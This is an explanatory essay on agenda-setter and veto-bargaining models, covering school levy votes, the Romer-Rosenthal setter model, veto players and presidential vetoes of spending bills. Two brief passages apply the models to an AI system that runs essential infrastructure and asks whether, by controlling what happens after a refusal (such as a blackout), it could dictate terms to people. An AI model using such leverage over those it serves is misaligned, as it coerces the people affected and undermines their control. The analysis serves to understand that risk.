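# Agenda-setter models and when veto power becomes directive power

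## Proposals, vetoes and what happens if nothing is agreed

An agenda-setter model describes a decision, such as a vote on a school budget, in which one party alone can make a proposal and the others can only accept or refuse it. Political scientists and economists use these models to work out how close the proposer can bring the result to what it wants, and how much the others can protect by refusing.

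In the autumn of 1985 the school board of Sandy, a town of 3,900 people east of Portland, Oregon, asked residents to approve a $2.2 million property tax, which would have cost the average homeowner $14 more than before. Voters had turned down earlier requests that year, and the board had since trimmed $114,000 from the budget, cutting back on athletics and dropping most instructional equipment. This time it warned that the schools would close if the tax failed. *Voters Threaten District Closures* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reports that the tax failed by 35 votes and the schools closed three days later. The board then called an emergency election on the same request.

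### Who proposes, who refuses, and who decides what follows

Three separate powers were at work in Sandy, and they are easy to confuse because people commonly describe each as having a say. The board had the power to propose. It wrote the budget, chose the amount and, within limits, decided when to ask again. The voters had the power to refuse and little else. One parent told the Los Angeles Times that voting the levy down was the only way to object to what was happening in the classroom.

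Oregon's constitution, not the board or the town's voters, determined what a refusal would lead to, by capping the property tax that a district could raise without a vote. The Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *School Finance Proposals Designed to Avert School Closures* (1985) traced the closures directly to this cap and to the schools' heavy reliance on property tax. Unlike a city, a school district that lost a tax vote could not turn to other taxes and fees, so it ran out of money if the cap was too low to run the schools and voters refused anything above it.

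Changing that rule required a statewide vote. In 1977 the legislature asked voters to let a district that had lost two levy elections collect the previous year's amount plus 6 percent, and they refused by 252,061 to 112,570. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Limits on School District Property Taxes, Measure 2 (May 1987)* records that 55.54 percent later approved a measure letting districts continue to levy up to the previous year's amount. After that, a board could put the same proposal to the same voters, but a no vote left the previous year's tax in place instead of closing the schools. Boards still proposed levies and voters could still reject them. Education Week (1989), which called the new rule a "safety net", counted 100 of Oregon's 303 districts that still had to put a levy on the ballot every year.

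The consequences of rejecting a school budget differ elsewhere. In Vermont, a district without a budget still gets some state money and may borrow up to 87 percent of the previous year's budget, which keeps the schools running for a while but not for a full year, according to the Vermont Agency of Education's *What Happens When a School Budget Doesn't Pass?* (2024). The New York State Education Department's *Budgeting Handbook* says that the board there may levy a tax, under a cap, for items that statute authorizes and for "ordinary contingent expenses". Vermont and New York are unusual in putting school budgets to a vote. Duncombe (2024) told Vermont's legislators in *School Budget Approval Process* that most states do not require local voters to approve a district's budget.

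### Outcomes on a line

The models compare cases like these by placing every possible outcome on a line. In this example, 0 stands for closed schools and 100 for the most expensive school system anyone in town would consider. The *setter*, here the board, is the only party that can make a proposal. A *vetoer* is a party that must agree before a proposal can take effect. The *fallback* is what happens if no proposal passes.

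Much of the literature uses "status quo" to mean the fallback, which can mislead. Tsebelis (2002) concedes in a footnote in *Veto Players* that "default outcome" would be more accurate, but keeps the usual phrase because the status quo and the default outcome are usually the same. They differed in Sandy, where the schools were open on the day of the vote and the fallback was closure.

The outcome a party likes best is its *ideal point*. The models usually assume that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a party likes outcomes less and less as they move away from its ideal point in either direction. Suppose a vetoer has an ideal point of 40 and the fallback is 20, a bare-bones school year. Which proposals will this vetoer accept? In the simplest version only distance matters: the vetoer compares how far the proposal and the fallback each lie from the ideal point and takes the nearer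 one, which is the rule that Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, give for a vetoer who knows what they want. The fallback is 20 points away from 40, so anything from 20 up to 60 is at least as good. That stretch is the *acceptance set*. One end of it is the fallback, and the other is the fallback's mirror image on the far side of the ideal point. In symbols, a vetoer with ideal point *v*, facing a fallback *f* that lies below it, accepts a proposal *p* when

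*f* ≤ *p* ≤ 2*v* − *f*.

The mirror image depends on symmetric preferences, which Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, treats as a separate assumption from single-peakedness. A voter with the same ideal point of 40 who minds overspending much more than underspending could refuse everything above 50, so the ideal point alone does not determine where the acceptance set ends.

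A proposal that needs the consent of several vetoers must fall inside all their acceptance sets. If a second vetoer has an ideal point of 30 and an acceptance set from 20 to 40, nothing above 40 can pass. The *winset* is the set of outcomes that can replace the fallback because everyone who must consent prefers them. With these two vetoers and a setter who wants more spending than either, the winset is everything between 20 and 40.

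*Blocking power* is the ability to keep the fallback in place by refusing proposals. *Directive power* is the ability to bring about an outcome at or near one's own ideal point, even when others must act to produce it. If the fallback is 20, a lone vetoer whose ideal point is 40 can keep the outcome at 20 but cannot get 40 unless somebody proposes it.

Montesquieu drew nearly the same distinction in the eighteenth century. In *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, a book of *The Spirit of the Laws*, he defines the "power of resolving" as the right to ordain something or to amend what others have ordained, and the "power of rejecting" as only "the right of annulling a resolution taken by another". His distinction concerns legal rights, whereas directive power concerns results. A party with no right to ordain anything may therefore still have a good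 deal of directive power if the others find its proposals hard to refuse.

The proposer and the voters can also both have little power. In Eagle Point, another Oregon town, the school board proposed budgets of nearly $5 million five times, and the voters refused all five. When William Marmon visited for *TIME*, the schools had been empty since October 15. The board could not pass a budget without the voters' approval, and the voters could not write one of their own.

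### The median voter, with and without competing proposals

Because an electorate has many voters, the modeller must also specify whose acceptance set counts. Suppose five voters with ideal points at 10, 25, 40, 55 and 80 decide by simple majority. The median voter is at 40, with two voters on each side.

If anyone may propose anything, the outcome will be 40. The voters at 10, 25 and 40 prefer 40 to any higher figure, and those at 40, 55 and 80 prefer it to any lower one, so no other proposal can defeat it. The median voter, at least, has a reason to propose it. This result is the economist Duncan Black's median voter theorem. According to Aldrich (2023), in *Duncan Black*, the theorem assumes that voters have single-peaked preferences and vote for what they prefer, that each vote is between two options, and that the agenda is open, meaning that everyone can propose any alternative at any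 time.

Under a closed agenda, only the board can make a proposal. Its ideal point is 90 and the fallback is 20. A proposal of 90 would fail because the voters at 10, 25 and 40 all prefer 20. The board therefore proposes 60. The voters at 55 and 80 prefer 60 to 20, and the voter at 40, who is equally far from both, votes yes by the usual convention for ties. The proposal passes by three votes to two. The board could propose 59 to avoid relying on the tie.

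A majority of these voters prefer 40 to 60, so 40 would win an open contest. But only the board can put 40 on the ballot, and it does not want 40. The median voter can reject 60, but in a single vote that leads to 20. As Romer and Rosenthal (1978) write in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, the median voter "cannot simply 'hold out'" for the outcome that free competition would have produced. The board's directive power also has a limit. The board gets 60, which is 20 points more than the median voter wants but 30 points less than it wants itself.

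One voter decided the outcome in this example, and the same holds more generally. Miller shows that if preferences are symmetric and a simple majority decides, a proposal beats the fallback exactly when the median voter prefers it. The analysis can therefore leave out the other voters and treat the electorate as a single vetoer.

A different voting rule makes a different voter decisive. In May 2026, a school budget in New Lebanon, New York, failed with 58.8 percent of the vote. It would have raised the tax levy by 6 percent, above the state's 4.3 percent limit for the district, so it needed a 60 percent majority. In WAMC's *New Lebanon parents frustrated by ongoing uncertainty after failed school budget vote* (2026), one parent put the shortfall at seven votes. To pass the budget, the board needed the support of a voter less keen on spending than the median voter, at about the point on the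 line where 40 percent of voters want less and 60 percent want the same or more.

Lopsided preferences can have a similar effect. Romer and Rosenthal do not assume that preferences are symmetric. In their hypothetical example, three voters decide how much to spend on replacing a bridge, and the decisive voter depends on the quality of the old bridge. The single vetoer on a line is therefore a useful simplification, and that vetoer need not be the voter in the middle.

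### Where the ideas came from

Black published his theorem in 1948 and deliberately left out where proposals come from: "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions", he wrote. The economist William Niskanen approached the subject by studying government agencies. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he assumed that agency heads want the largest total budget they can get, and observed that an agency provides its whole output for a lump sum instead of selling it by the unit. Whoever funds the agency therefore faces an all-or-nothing choice, an insight he credited to Gordon Tullock. Niskanen's 1971 book first treated funders as passive and only later let them pursue their own interests, as The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) recounts.

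Romer and Rosenthal combined the two lines of work by giving a budget-maximizer like Niskanen's sole control over what voters much like Black's could vote on. They noted that a setter such as a school superintendent may sincerely believe that more schooling is good for the town. They simplified the rest to a single vote with full turnout and a setter who knows every voter's preferences. They found that the worse the fallback is, the more the setter gains. Rosenthal (1990) admitted in *The Setter Model* that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

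The political scientist Tsebelis began instead with the parties that can refuse a proposal. *Veto Players* uses the size of the winset to explain why some governments can change policy easily and others hardly at all, and treats the agenda setter as the veto player who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to the rest. The oldest statement of the problem that Tsebelis could find is by the Roman historian Livy, who described tribunes coming to be despised because they had only a veto while the other party held executive power.

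The same structure appears outside budgeting. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) gives the examples of a prosecutor who chooses the charges a jury will decide on and a search committee that proposes a candidate to the organization that is hiring.

An AI system that runs something people depend on might hold one or more of the three powers. It might draft the options, be able to refuse, or control what happens when people reject its proposal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization can have full authority to switch such a system off and still lack a workable alternative to it. The question is whether an AI in that position could dictate terms.

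In Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 model, the law generally specifies the fallback, which is "not subject to the setter's control". The Sandy board could warn voters that the schools would close, but it had not written the tax limit that made the warning credible. An AI that could choose what follows a refusal would have more power than the setter in the model, so the model does not cover that case as it stands.

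## How a worse fallback gives the proposer more

The simplest version of the model has one setter, one vetoer, one proposal and a fallback that neither party can change. Each knows exactly what the other wants. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) uses this version as the core of a family of models covering treaties that a legislature cannot amend, budgets put to voters and, as its main example, bills that Congress sends to a president who may veto them.

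### Working backwards from the vetoer's choice

In the literature, *c* usually stands for the setter's ideal point, *p* for the vetoer's (*v* in the earlier formula) and *q* for the fallback (earlier *f*). Suppose *q* < *p* < *c*, as when a school board wants to spend more than the voters do and a no vote would leave the schools with very little.

Game theorists solve the model by starting with the last move. When the vetoer's turn comes, only the proposal and the fallback are still possible, so a vetoer who cares only about distance accepts anything from *q* up to its mirror image, 2*p* − *q*. The setter can work this out beforehand. If its own ideal point is among the proposals that would pass, it proposes that. Otherwise it goes as far toward its ideal point as the vetoer will tolerate. The outcome is the smaller of two numbers:

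outcome = min(*c*, 2*p* − *q*).

Take a vetoer at 50 and a setter at 80.

| Fallback | Vetoer accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 30 to 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 80 |

Between 50 and 20, every point taken off the fallback adds a point to the outcome. At 20 the setter gets its ideal point, and the gains stop. This is the *threshold fallback*, *q* = 2*p* − *c*, at which the vetoer is as far from the fallback as from the setter's ideal point. A fallback of 0 makes refusal much worse for the vetoer than a fallback of 20 does, but the outcome is the same.

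The vetoer gains nothing from the agreement when the fallback is at or above the threshold. With a fallback of 40, it ends up 10 points from its ideal point whether it accepts 60 or refuses. With a fallback of 0, accepting 80 leaves it 30 points from its ideal point, while refusing would leave it 50 points away. It gains from this agreement only because the setter does not want to go past 80, and it would still be much better off with a fallback of 40.

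If the fallback moves to 60, between the two ideal points, the outcome stays at 60 because the vetoer wants less and the setter wants more. If the fallback is 95, beyond the setter's ideal point, the setter proposes 80 and the vetoer accepts, since 80 is closer to 50 than 95 is. The setter also gets its ideal point when that point lies between the fallback and the vetoer's ideal point. For example, with a fallback of 20, a setter who wants 45 gets 45, even though the vetoer would have preferred 50.

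As the fallback rises from 0 to 100, the outcome stays at 80 at first, falls to 50, then climbs back to 80 and stays there. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) includes an exercise in showing that, over part of this range, a higher fallback produces a lower outcome. The vetoer gets its own ideal point only when the fallback is already there. *Veto Games* (Miller, 2000) argues that when the fallback is extreme, an American president would sign such a wide range of bills that even a veto Congress cannot override may not affect the result.

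The setter gets these results only if it looks ahead. Miller compares a Congress that anticipates the president's response with a "sincere" one that passes its favorite bill. With a fallback of 40, the sincere Congress passes 80, the president vetoes it and the outcome is 40, although both Congress and the president would have preferred 55. The Congress that looks ahead passes 60, and the president accepts it.

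If the setter looks ahead and knows the vetoer's preferences, the vetoer never refuses a proposal. Cameron and McCarty warn against concluding from this that a rarely used veto is a weak one. With a fallback of 40, the possibility of a veto makes the setter propose 60 instead of 80. The fallback can likewise determine the outcome without ever taking effect. Because no proposal is refused in this version of the model, explaining the closure of the Sandy schools requires another assumption, such as that the board was unsure how the town would vote. A year after their original paper, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) considered uncertain turnout and repeated elections in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*. The vetoer may also be unsure what it is voting on. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows that a vetoer who may be unable to judge a proposal will often refuse even a good one.

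Working backwards also rules out promises that the vetoer would not keep. Suppose the fallback is 0 and the vetoer announces it will refuse everything except 50. If the setter believed this, it would propose 50, because it prefers 50 to 0. But the setter knows that if it proposes 80, the vetoer will prefer that to 0. Miller shows that a vetoer who could bind itself in advance would take over the setter's advantage.

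### When the fallback is not a point on the line

Some fallbacks can't be placed on the same scale as the proposals. Suppose a town is negotiating a contract with the operator of its power grid, and the numbers from 0 to 100 stand for possible terms, with higher numbers better for the operator. If the town refuses the terms, the power goes off. A blackout has no position on this scale, so it has no mirror image.

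The model needs only a small change to handle this. Romer and Rosenthal had already written the voter's rule as a comparison of utilities: vote yes if the proposal is worth at least as much as the fallback. Let *L* be the town's loss from a blackout, measured in the same units as its distance from its ideal terms. The town accepts terms *x* whenever

|*x* − *p*| ≤ *L*,

which means anything from *p* − *L* to *p* + *L*. An operator who wants more than the town does, and who prefers a deal to a blackout, gets the smaller of *c* and *p* + *L*. It gets its own ideal terms only if

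*L* ≥ *c* − *p*.

With the town at 50 and the operator at 80, a blackout that causes the town a loss of 10 yields terms of 60. A loss of 30 yields 80, and so does a loss of 1,000. The earlier formula covers the special case where the fallback lies on the line below *p*, so *L* is *p* − *q*.

*L* measures how bad the blackout would be for this town, given what else the town could do, rather than the hours without electricity. A town with its own generators has a smaller *L* than one without them, even if the operator can switch off the same lines in both.

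The operator's own losses affect whether it will make a deal, but not the best terms it can get. With *L* at 10, those terms are 60, which is 20 short of what it wants. If it would lose only 5 in a blackout, it would rather have the blackout than settle for 60. The town still won't agree to more than 60, so the two sides fail to reach a deal.

The condition on *L* also limits what any threat in the model can secure, because the vetoer will refuse a demand that it thinks worse than the threat. Suppose the operator demands control of the town's police and courts, and the townspeople would rather sit in the dark than agree. Lengthening the blackout will secure this demand only if the blackout becomes at least as bad for them as giving up that control, though a shorter one may still secure many smaller demands. Whether an AI could dictate terms by controlling a fallback therefore depends on the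 terms. The same threat might secure a higher price for electricity but fail to secure a surrender of political control.

### Romer and Rosenthal's two propositions

Romer and Rosenthal proved their results for a whole electorate. In their first proposition, one fallback *dominates* another if every voter likes it at least as well and at least one voter likes it more. They show that the setter can never get a larger budget approved under the dominating fallback than under the dominated one. Anyone who would vote for a proposal over the better fallback would also vote for it over the worse one, so every proposal that passes under the better fallback also passes under the worse one, and some larger ones may pass too. The proof depends only on how voters rank the fallbacks, not on how much money each one spends, so it covers blackouts as well as budgets.

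Voters often disagree about which fallback is worse, because some of them want low spending. The second proposition covers this case. Both fallbacks are now spending levels on the same line as the proposals, and both are below the median voter's ideal point. The lower fallback gives the setter at least as large a budget as the higher one.

The earlier example, with voters at 10, 25, 40, 55 and 80, shows why the disagreement does not hurt the setter. The board wants 90 and could pass 60 with a fallback of 20. If the fallback drops to 10, the voter at 10 is pleased, but that voter would have voted against 60 anyway. Anyone who preferred 60 to 20 must have an ideal point above 20, and so likes 10 even less than 20. The board therefore loses no votes, and it can now raise its proposal to 70, the most that the voter at 40 will accept.

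If the fallback is 0, meaning the schools close, the board gets 80. To get its ideal of 90, it would need a fallback of −10, which is not on the line. Even the worst possible fallback may therefore not be bad enough to give a setter its ideal point.

In most of Romer and Rosenthal's paper, the setter has no ideal point because it always wants a bigger budget. They also consider a setter drawn from whichever group wants the most spending, and find that this changes little. This setter proposes its own ideal point when it could have passed a bigger budget, and otherwise behaves as before.

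One consequence struck them as "seemingly perverse and paradoxical": voters may be better off if the setter can impose some taxes without asking them. Suppose the board in the example needs a vote for every dollar, so that the fallback is 0 and the outcome is 80. If the board can instead spend up to 30 without a vote, the fallback becomes 30, the voter at 40 will accept nothing above 50, and the outcome falls to 50. Four of the five voters, all except the one at 80, prefer this. They were worse off voting on every dollar because rejecting the board's proposal would have left spending at 0. Oregon's 1987 safety net raised the fallback in much this way, and Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that it sharply limited what boards could win by threatening closure.

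### A bad bridge and a zero budget

In Romer and Rosenthal's example of three voters and a bridge, a highway department wants to replace the old bridge, which is the fallback. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get approved, even though ordinary cost-benefit reasoning suggests that the best size for a new bridge, if one is worth building at all, does not depend on the condition of the old one. The voters approve nothing if the old bridge is good enough, but if it is bad enough, they approve a replacement so expensive that all three would prefer a cheaper one.

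In Romer and Rosenthal's diagram, the decisive voter changes four times as the old bridge improves. They give no figures, but an invented example shows why such changes happen. Voter A wants to spend 40, B wants 30 and C wants 60, and A minds each point of overspending twice as much as the others do. Suppose keeping the old bridge would be as bad for each voter as 16 points of overspending is for B or C. Then A will accept spending up to 48, B up to 46 and C up to 76. The department needs two votes, so it proposes 48 and wins with A and C. If the old bridge is worse, so that the 16 becomes 40, A will accept up to 60 but B will accept up to 70. The department proposes 70 and wins with B and C, while A, whose ideal point is the median, votes no. For this reason Romer and Rosenthal consider it misleading to assume, as Niskanen did, that the group with middling demands is always decisive.

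Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning, more speculatively, to zero-base budgeting, a reform then before Congress. The government would periodically review each program as if its budget were starting from nothing. The sponsors wanted to get rid of outdated programs. Critics mostly objected to the workload, or to putting national defense at zero during a review. Romer and Rosenthal also saw a danger that the reform might strengthen the agencies it was meant to discipline. If Congress wants a program to continue, and the agency that runs it controls the proposal, the agency can use a fallback of zero as a threat. If Congress prefers a budget of 50 and the agency prefers 80, a fallback of 45 gives the agency 55, whereas a fallback of zero gives it 80.

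The warning applies only to programs that a majority would not be willing to lose, and to committees too overloaded to write their own alternatives. Zero-base budgeting would eliminate useless programs, as its sponsors intended. But for important programs that agencies continue to propose, Romer and Rosenthal thought that a fallback above zero would control spending better.

### The ultimatum game

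Economists often study the setter's advantage in an even simpler form, the ultimatum game. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, say $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing.

Osborne solves the game by working backwards. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, because refusing yields nothing, and is indifferent between accepting and refusing an offer of zero. If the responder would refuse zero, the proposer has no best offer, since half of any positive offer would also be accepted and would cost less. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts. If the money comes in whole cents, the proposer may also offer one cent in equilibrium.

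In the terms used above, the responder's ideal is the whole $10. The proposer's ideal division leaves the responder $10 short of that, and so does a refusal. *L* therefore equals the distance between the two ideals, which puts the fallback at the threshold where the proposer can take everything. If somebody paid the responder $3 for refusing, *L* would fall to 7 and the proposer would have to offer $3. In the ultimatum game, though, one player loses every dollar the other gains, whereas a school board at 90 and a voter at 40 would agree that spending 95 is worse than spending 90.

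Osborne also considers a *holdup game*, in which the responder first chooses how much effort to put into producing the money the two will divide. The responder expects to receive nothing, so makes little effort, even if slightly more would have produced a far larger sum. A proposer with this much power can therefore end up with all of a small sum. Osborne notes that the same result can occur whenever the proposer takes enough of the extra money to make the effort not worthwhile, even if the proposer doesn't take everything.

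People reject small offers fairly often, so the theory overstates the proposer's power over a responder who cares about fairness or reputation. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, point out that people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not in two-person bargaining. The theory also predicts a different split when several proposers compete for one responder's acceptance. Each has a reason to offer slightly more than the others, so the responder gets nearly the whole sum.

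### Competing proposals and the right to amend

Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the setter's position would move the outcome to the median voter's ideal point or leave the setter with some of its power. The result depends on who competes for the position.

In the earlier example, the vetoer is at 50, the setter at 80 and the fallback at 0. Suppose a second party with an ideal point of 30 can also make a proposal, and the vetoer picks whichever it likes better. The setter can no longer get 80, because the second party can propose 30, which is closer to 50. The setter can answer with 69, the second party with 32, and so on until both are at 50. But if the second party's ideal point is 70, it proposes 70 and stops. The setter cannot do better, because the vetoer prefers 70 to anything higher. When all the proposers want more than the vetoer, competition lowers the outcome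 only to what the most moderate of them wants.

A vetoer who can amend can make the proposal that the proposer left out. Under what legislatures call a closed rule, members must accept or reject a committee's bill as written. If they can amend it, they change 80 to 50 and pass that, whether the fallback is 40 or 0. The committee's remaining power is to withhold the bill, which it would do with a fallback of 60 because it prefers 60 to the members' 50.

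Several researchers have since studied what happens when anyone can make a proposal or when the right to propose changes hands. *Running against the status quo* (Ingberman 1985) compares competitive and monopolized agendas over a series of referendums, and ranks types of institution by the size of the budgets they produce. The ranking holds across a wide range of conditions. In *Propose or Vote* (Gersbach 2025), each member of a group chooses between making a proposal and voting on the proposals of others. A lone proposer away from the median cannot last, because the median member could make a competing proposal and win.

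Open entry can still produce an extreme result. In Gersbach's example, four people have ideal points at −4, −3, 3 and 4. If the two at the ends propose their own ideal points, the two in the middle split their votes and a coin toss decides. The person at −3 could propose something milder, but would then give up a vote, and the remaining voter, at 3, would favor the other side. Nobody gains by changing their choice, so the outcome is either −4 or 4. With an odd number of people and voting that repeats until one proposal survives, the only equilibrium is the median person's ideal point. Gersbach suggests making an even number odd by adding a machine that casts one extra vote.

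Choosing proposers at random can also limit their power. Gersbach and Valkanova (2024), in *Voting with Random Proposers*, study a procedure in which a randomly chosen member makes a proposal in each round, the group votes between it and the previous round's winner, and only the last winner takes effect. The last proposer is in the position of Romer and Rosenthal's setter, with the previous winner as the fallback. Suppose that the median is at 50 and the first proposer's ideal point is 35. If the first proposer gets 40 through, a final proposer from the other side can move the outcome to 60. If the first proposal is 50, no other proposal can beat it in the final round. Most early proposers therefore choose the median's ideal point, although those at the extremes may take the risk of proposing their own. When preferences are fairly balanced around the median, two rounds are enough to reach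 the median's ideal point, whatever the original fallback was.

A single setter's proposal always produces a decision, but open competition may not. In the bridge example, for some old bridges of middling quality, competition never reaches a stable outcome because for every option, a majority prefers another.

These remedies also assume that the winning proposal will take effect whether or not the original setter likes it. That is true of a school budget, but not of the town's power grid if only the operator can keep the power on. If the town makes the proposal instead, it will want to propose 50. The operator, which prefers 80, will agree to that only if it would lose at least 30 from a blackout. If it would lose 10, the town has to offer 70. If the operator would lose nothing and the town would lose 30 or more, the town has to propose 80.

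## What a veto can win without the power to propose

Many vetoers would suffer if the fallback took effect, unlike a grid operator that loses nothing from a blackout. Often several actors hold a veto, and they may want different things.

### Several vetoers on one line

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) treats presidents, legislative chambers and coalition parties alike, as players who must agree to a change. The difficulty of changing policy depends on how many of them there are and how far apart their positions are.

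Suppose two vetoers have ideal points of 40 and 60. If the fallback is 20, the vetoer at 40 accepts anything up to 60 and the vetoer at 60 accepts anything up to 100, so the winset runs from 20 to 60. If the fallback is 90, both want less, but the vetoer at 60 refuses to go below 30, so the winset runs from 30 to 90. If the fallback is between 40 and 60, one wants less and the other wants more, so no change pleases both. The range from 40 to 60 is the *core*, the set of outcomes that the vetoers will never unanimously agree to leave. Wikisum's *Tsebelis*, a set of student notes on *Veto Players*, treats a larger core and a smaller winset as "essentially the same thing".

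A third vetoer at 50 changes nothing. It accepts anything up to 80 when the fallback is 20, and anything down to 10 when the fallback is 90, so it never objects to a change that the other two both want. In Tsebelis's terms, the other two *absorb* it, as they would any number of vetoers between 40 and 60.

If a third vetoer is added at 25 and the fallback is 20, the new vetoer refuses everything above 30, so the winset shrinks to the range from 20 to 30. The core now runs from 25 to 60, so a fallback of 35 stays in place, although the other two vetoers would have raised it. With a fallback of 90, the third vetoer has no effect, because it will accept even deeper cuts than the others. The effect of vetoers therefore depends on where they stand and where the fallback is, as well as on how many there are.

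Absorption also works when a decision has two dimensions, such as how much to tax and how to divide the money. Suppose three vetoers' preferred outcomes form the corners of a triangle, and all three vetoers prefer some proposal to the fallback. A straight line midway between the proposal and the fallback, at right angles to the segment joining them, separates those who prefer the proposal from those who prefer the fallback. All three corners are on the proposal's side, so the rest of the triangle is too, and a fourth vetoer anywhere inside it must also prefer the proposal.

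If a setter wants 90 and the fallback is 20, it gets 60 when it faces the vetoers at 40 and 60. With the extra vetoer at 25, it gets only 30. Tsebelis concludes that control of the agenda matters less as the winset shrinks, and not at all when nothing can pass. With the fallback at 50, no proposal can pass, so it doesn't matter who writes it.

The vetoer at 25 has a lot of blocking power, bringing the outcome down from 60 to 30, but it still doesn't get 25. Extra vetoers give little protection when all of them dread the fallback. If a refusal caused a blackout that meant a 65-point loss for each of these three vetoers, they would all accept 90.

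Tsebelis finds the same pattern in real legislatures. Until the Single European Act took effect in 1987, the governments of the European Community in practice decided by unanimity, so each had a veto. Once a qualified majority was enough, the Community passed hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed its single market within five years. In France, a right-wing majority tried to govern by ordinance under President Mitterrand, but he refused to sign. The majority then had to put the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A president from the majority's own side would not have counted as a separate veto player, because he would have shared its preferences.

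The political scientist David Mayhew found no significant difference in the number of important American laws between periods when one party controlled Congress and the presidency and periods when control was divided. This seemed to count against the theory. Tsebelis replies that the minority party usually has a veto anyway, because it takes three-fifths of the Senate to end a filibuster. This is plausible, but it means that researchers must count the vetoers correctly, including those the constitution doesn't mention, before they can use the theory to predict anything.

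### Why the president can cut spending but not raise it

A veto helps its holder only against proposals that the holder likes less than the fallback, so it works in only one direction. Suppose the median member of Congress wants to give an agency 50 and the fallback is 20. A president who wants 30 will accept up to 40, so Congress passes 40. A president who wants 80 would like more than 50, but a veto would bring about 20, which is even further from 80. Congress therefore passes 50 and the president signs.

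In *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, Kiewiet and McCubbins (1988) tested this asymmetry on annual US spending bills. Their model also allows Congress to override a veto with a two-thirds vote, which weakens the president further. The decisive legislator is then the one who wants more spending than a third of the members do. If that legislator wants 34, Congress can pass 48 over the president's objection, and the president who wants 30 cuts spending by 2 points instead of 10.

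The fallback in these negotiations was usually low. If the fiscal year began without a spending bill, an agency's funding legally fell to zero, but Congress routinely passed a temporary continuing resolution. A long-standing formula set the agency's spending at the previous year's rate or, if the House or both chambers had already passed a bill, at the lowest of the rates on offer. Kiewiet and McCubbins explain the formula as protection against the committee that writes the bills, which might otherwise have threatened to leave agencies with no funding.

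They collected presidents' requests and final appropriations for 43 federal agencies from fiscal 1948 to 1979, 1,230 cases in all. When the president requested no more than Congress appropriated, they inferred that the president wanted to spend less than Congress did and so had a useful veto. They estimated how closely appropriations followed requests, measuring both against the previous year's funding.

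| | President wants less than Congress | President wants more than Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of the president's request | 1.01 | 0.461 |
| Standard error | 0.210 | 0.091 |

An effect of 1 means that a request 10 percent higher goes with an appropriation about 10 percent higher. When presidents wanted more than Congress, a request 10 percent higher went with an appropriation less than 5 percent higher. Congress's own circumstances mattered mainly in those cases. For example, agencies got about 3 percent more in election years, but only when the president wanted more than Congress.

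The model strictly implies that the smaller effect should be zero. Kiewiet and McCubbins suggest that presidents also have informal influence, and that Congress bundles many agencies into one bill, which leaves room for trades. A more awkward problem is that the method sorts cases into two groups by comparing request with appropriation, then uses the same two numbers in the regression, so the sorting could itself create a gap. They replaced the sorting with probabilities estimated from other facts, such as the president's party. That helps, but their substitute for the requests had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the actual requests.

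Presidents vetoed 18 appropriations bills between 1948 and 1979, and never because a bill provided too little money. In 1978, Jimmy Carter vetoed a public works bill that cost less than he had requested, but he objected that its new projects would commit the government to higher spending later.

Ronald Reagan wanted less domestic spending than Congress did, but more defense spending. He had considerable success in holding domestic spending down. On defense, Congress granted almost all of the 26 percent increase he requested for fiscal 1982, but approved only 1 percent when he requested 17 percent for fiscal 1986.

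If the fallback is high, the veto works the other way. Without new legislation, farm price supports would revert to levels set in a 1938 law, far above the existing ones, so a president could use the veto to get higher supports than Congress wanted, but not lower ones.

### The veto that nobody uses

A veto can change policy without being used, as Cameron and McCarty point out. The count of eighteen vetoes in 32 years may therefore understate the veto's effect. In the example above, leaving overrides aside, Congress passes 40 if the president wants 30 but only 30 if the president wants 25, and neither president vetoes anything.

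Measuring a veto's power requires looking at how proposals change with the vetoer's preferences. Kiewiet and McCubbins did this and found that presidents had influenced bills they signed. Cameron and McCarty suggest another measure, how often bills pass against the president's wishes. Some historians believe that a norm kept early presidents from using the veto except to defend the Constitution. If so, bills should have passed against presidents' wishes more often before that norm broke down than afterwards.

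The vetoes that do happen need a separate explanation. Congress may have misjudged the president, whose threats can also signal what would be acceptable. Kiewiet and McCubbins think the two sides are mostly taking public positions, since presidents nearly always announce a veto of a spending bill beforehand.

### When everyone needs the same party's consent

In all these cases a refusal leads to a fixed fallback. A veto can be worth far more if it leads to another proposal, perhaps from someone else. At the 1945 San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations, delegates of smaller countries feared that the permanent members of the Security Council would use their vetoes to impose decisions as well as block them (Nunnari 2021, *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*). *Voting and Vetoing* (Winter 1996) gave this fear a theoretical basis by showing that committee members without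 a veto can end up with nothing.

For example, suppose a committee of three has to divide a sum of money, and a proposal needs the votes of the veto holder and one other member. In each round, a randomly chosen member makes a proposal. If it fails, some of the money is lost and a new round begins. If an ordinary member holds out for a better share, the veto holder can seek the other ordinary member's vote instead, but no proposal can pass without the veto holder.

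Let π be the veto holder's chance of being picked in a given round, with the other two sharing the remaining chances equally. Let δ be the fraction of the money that survives a failed proposal. The veto holder expects a share *v* and each of the others expects *w*. A proposer buys the vote it needs by offering what that member could expect from waiting, which is δ*v* or δ*w*, and keeps the rest. Therefore

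*v* = π(1 − δ*w*) + (1 − π)δ*v*, where *w* = (1 − *v*)/2,

which gives

*v* = π(2 − δ) / (2 − 2δ + πδ).

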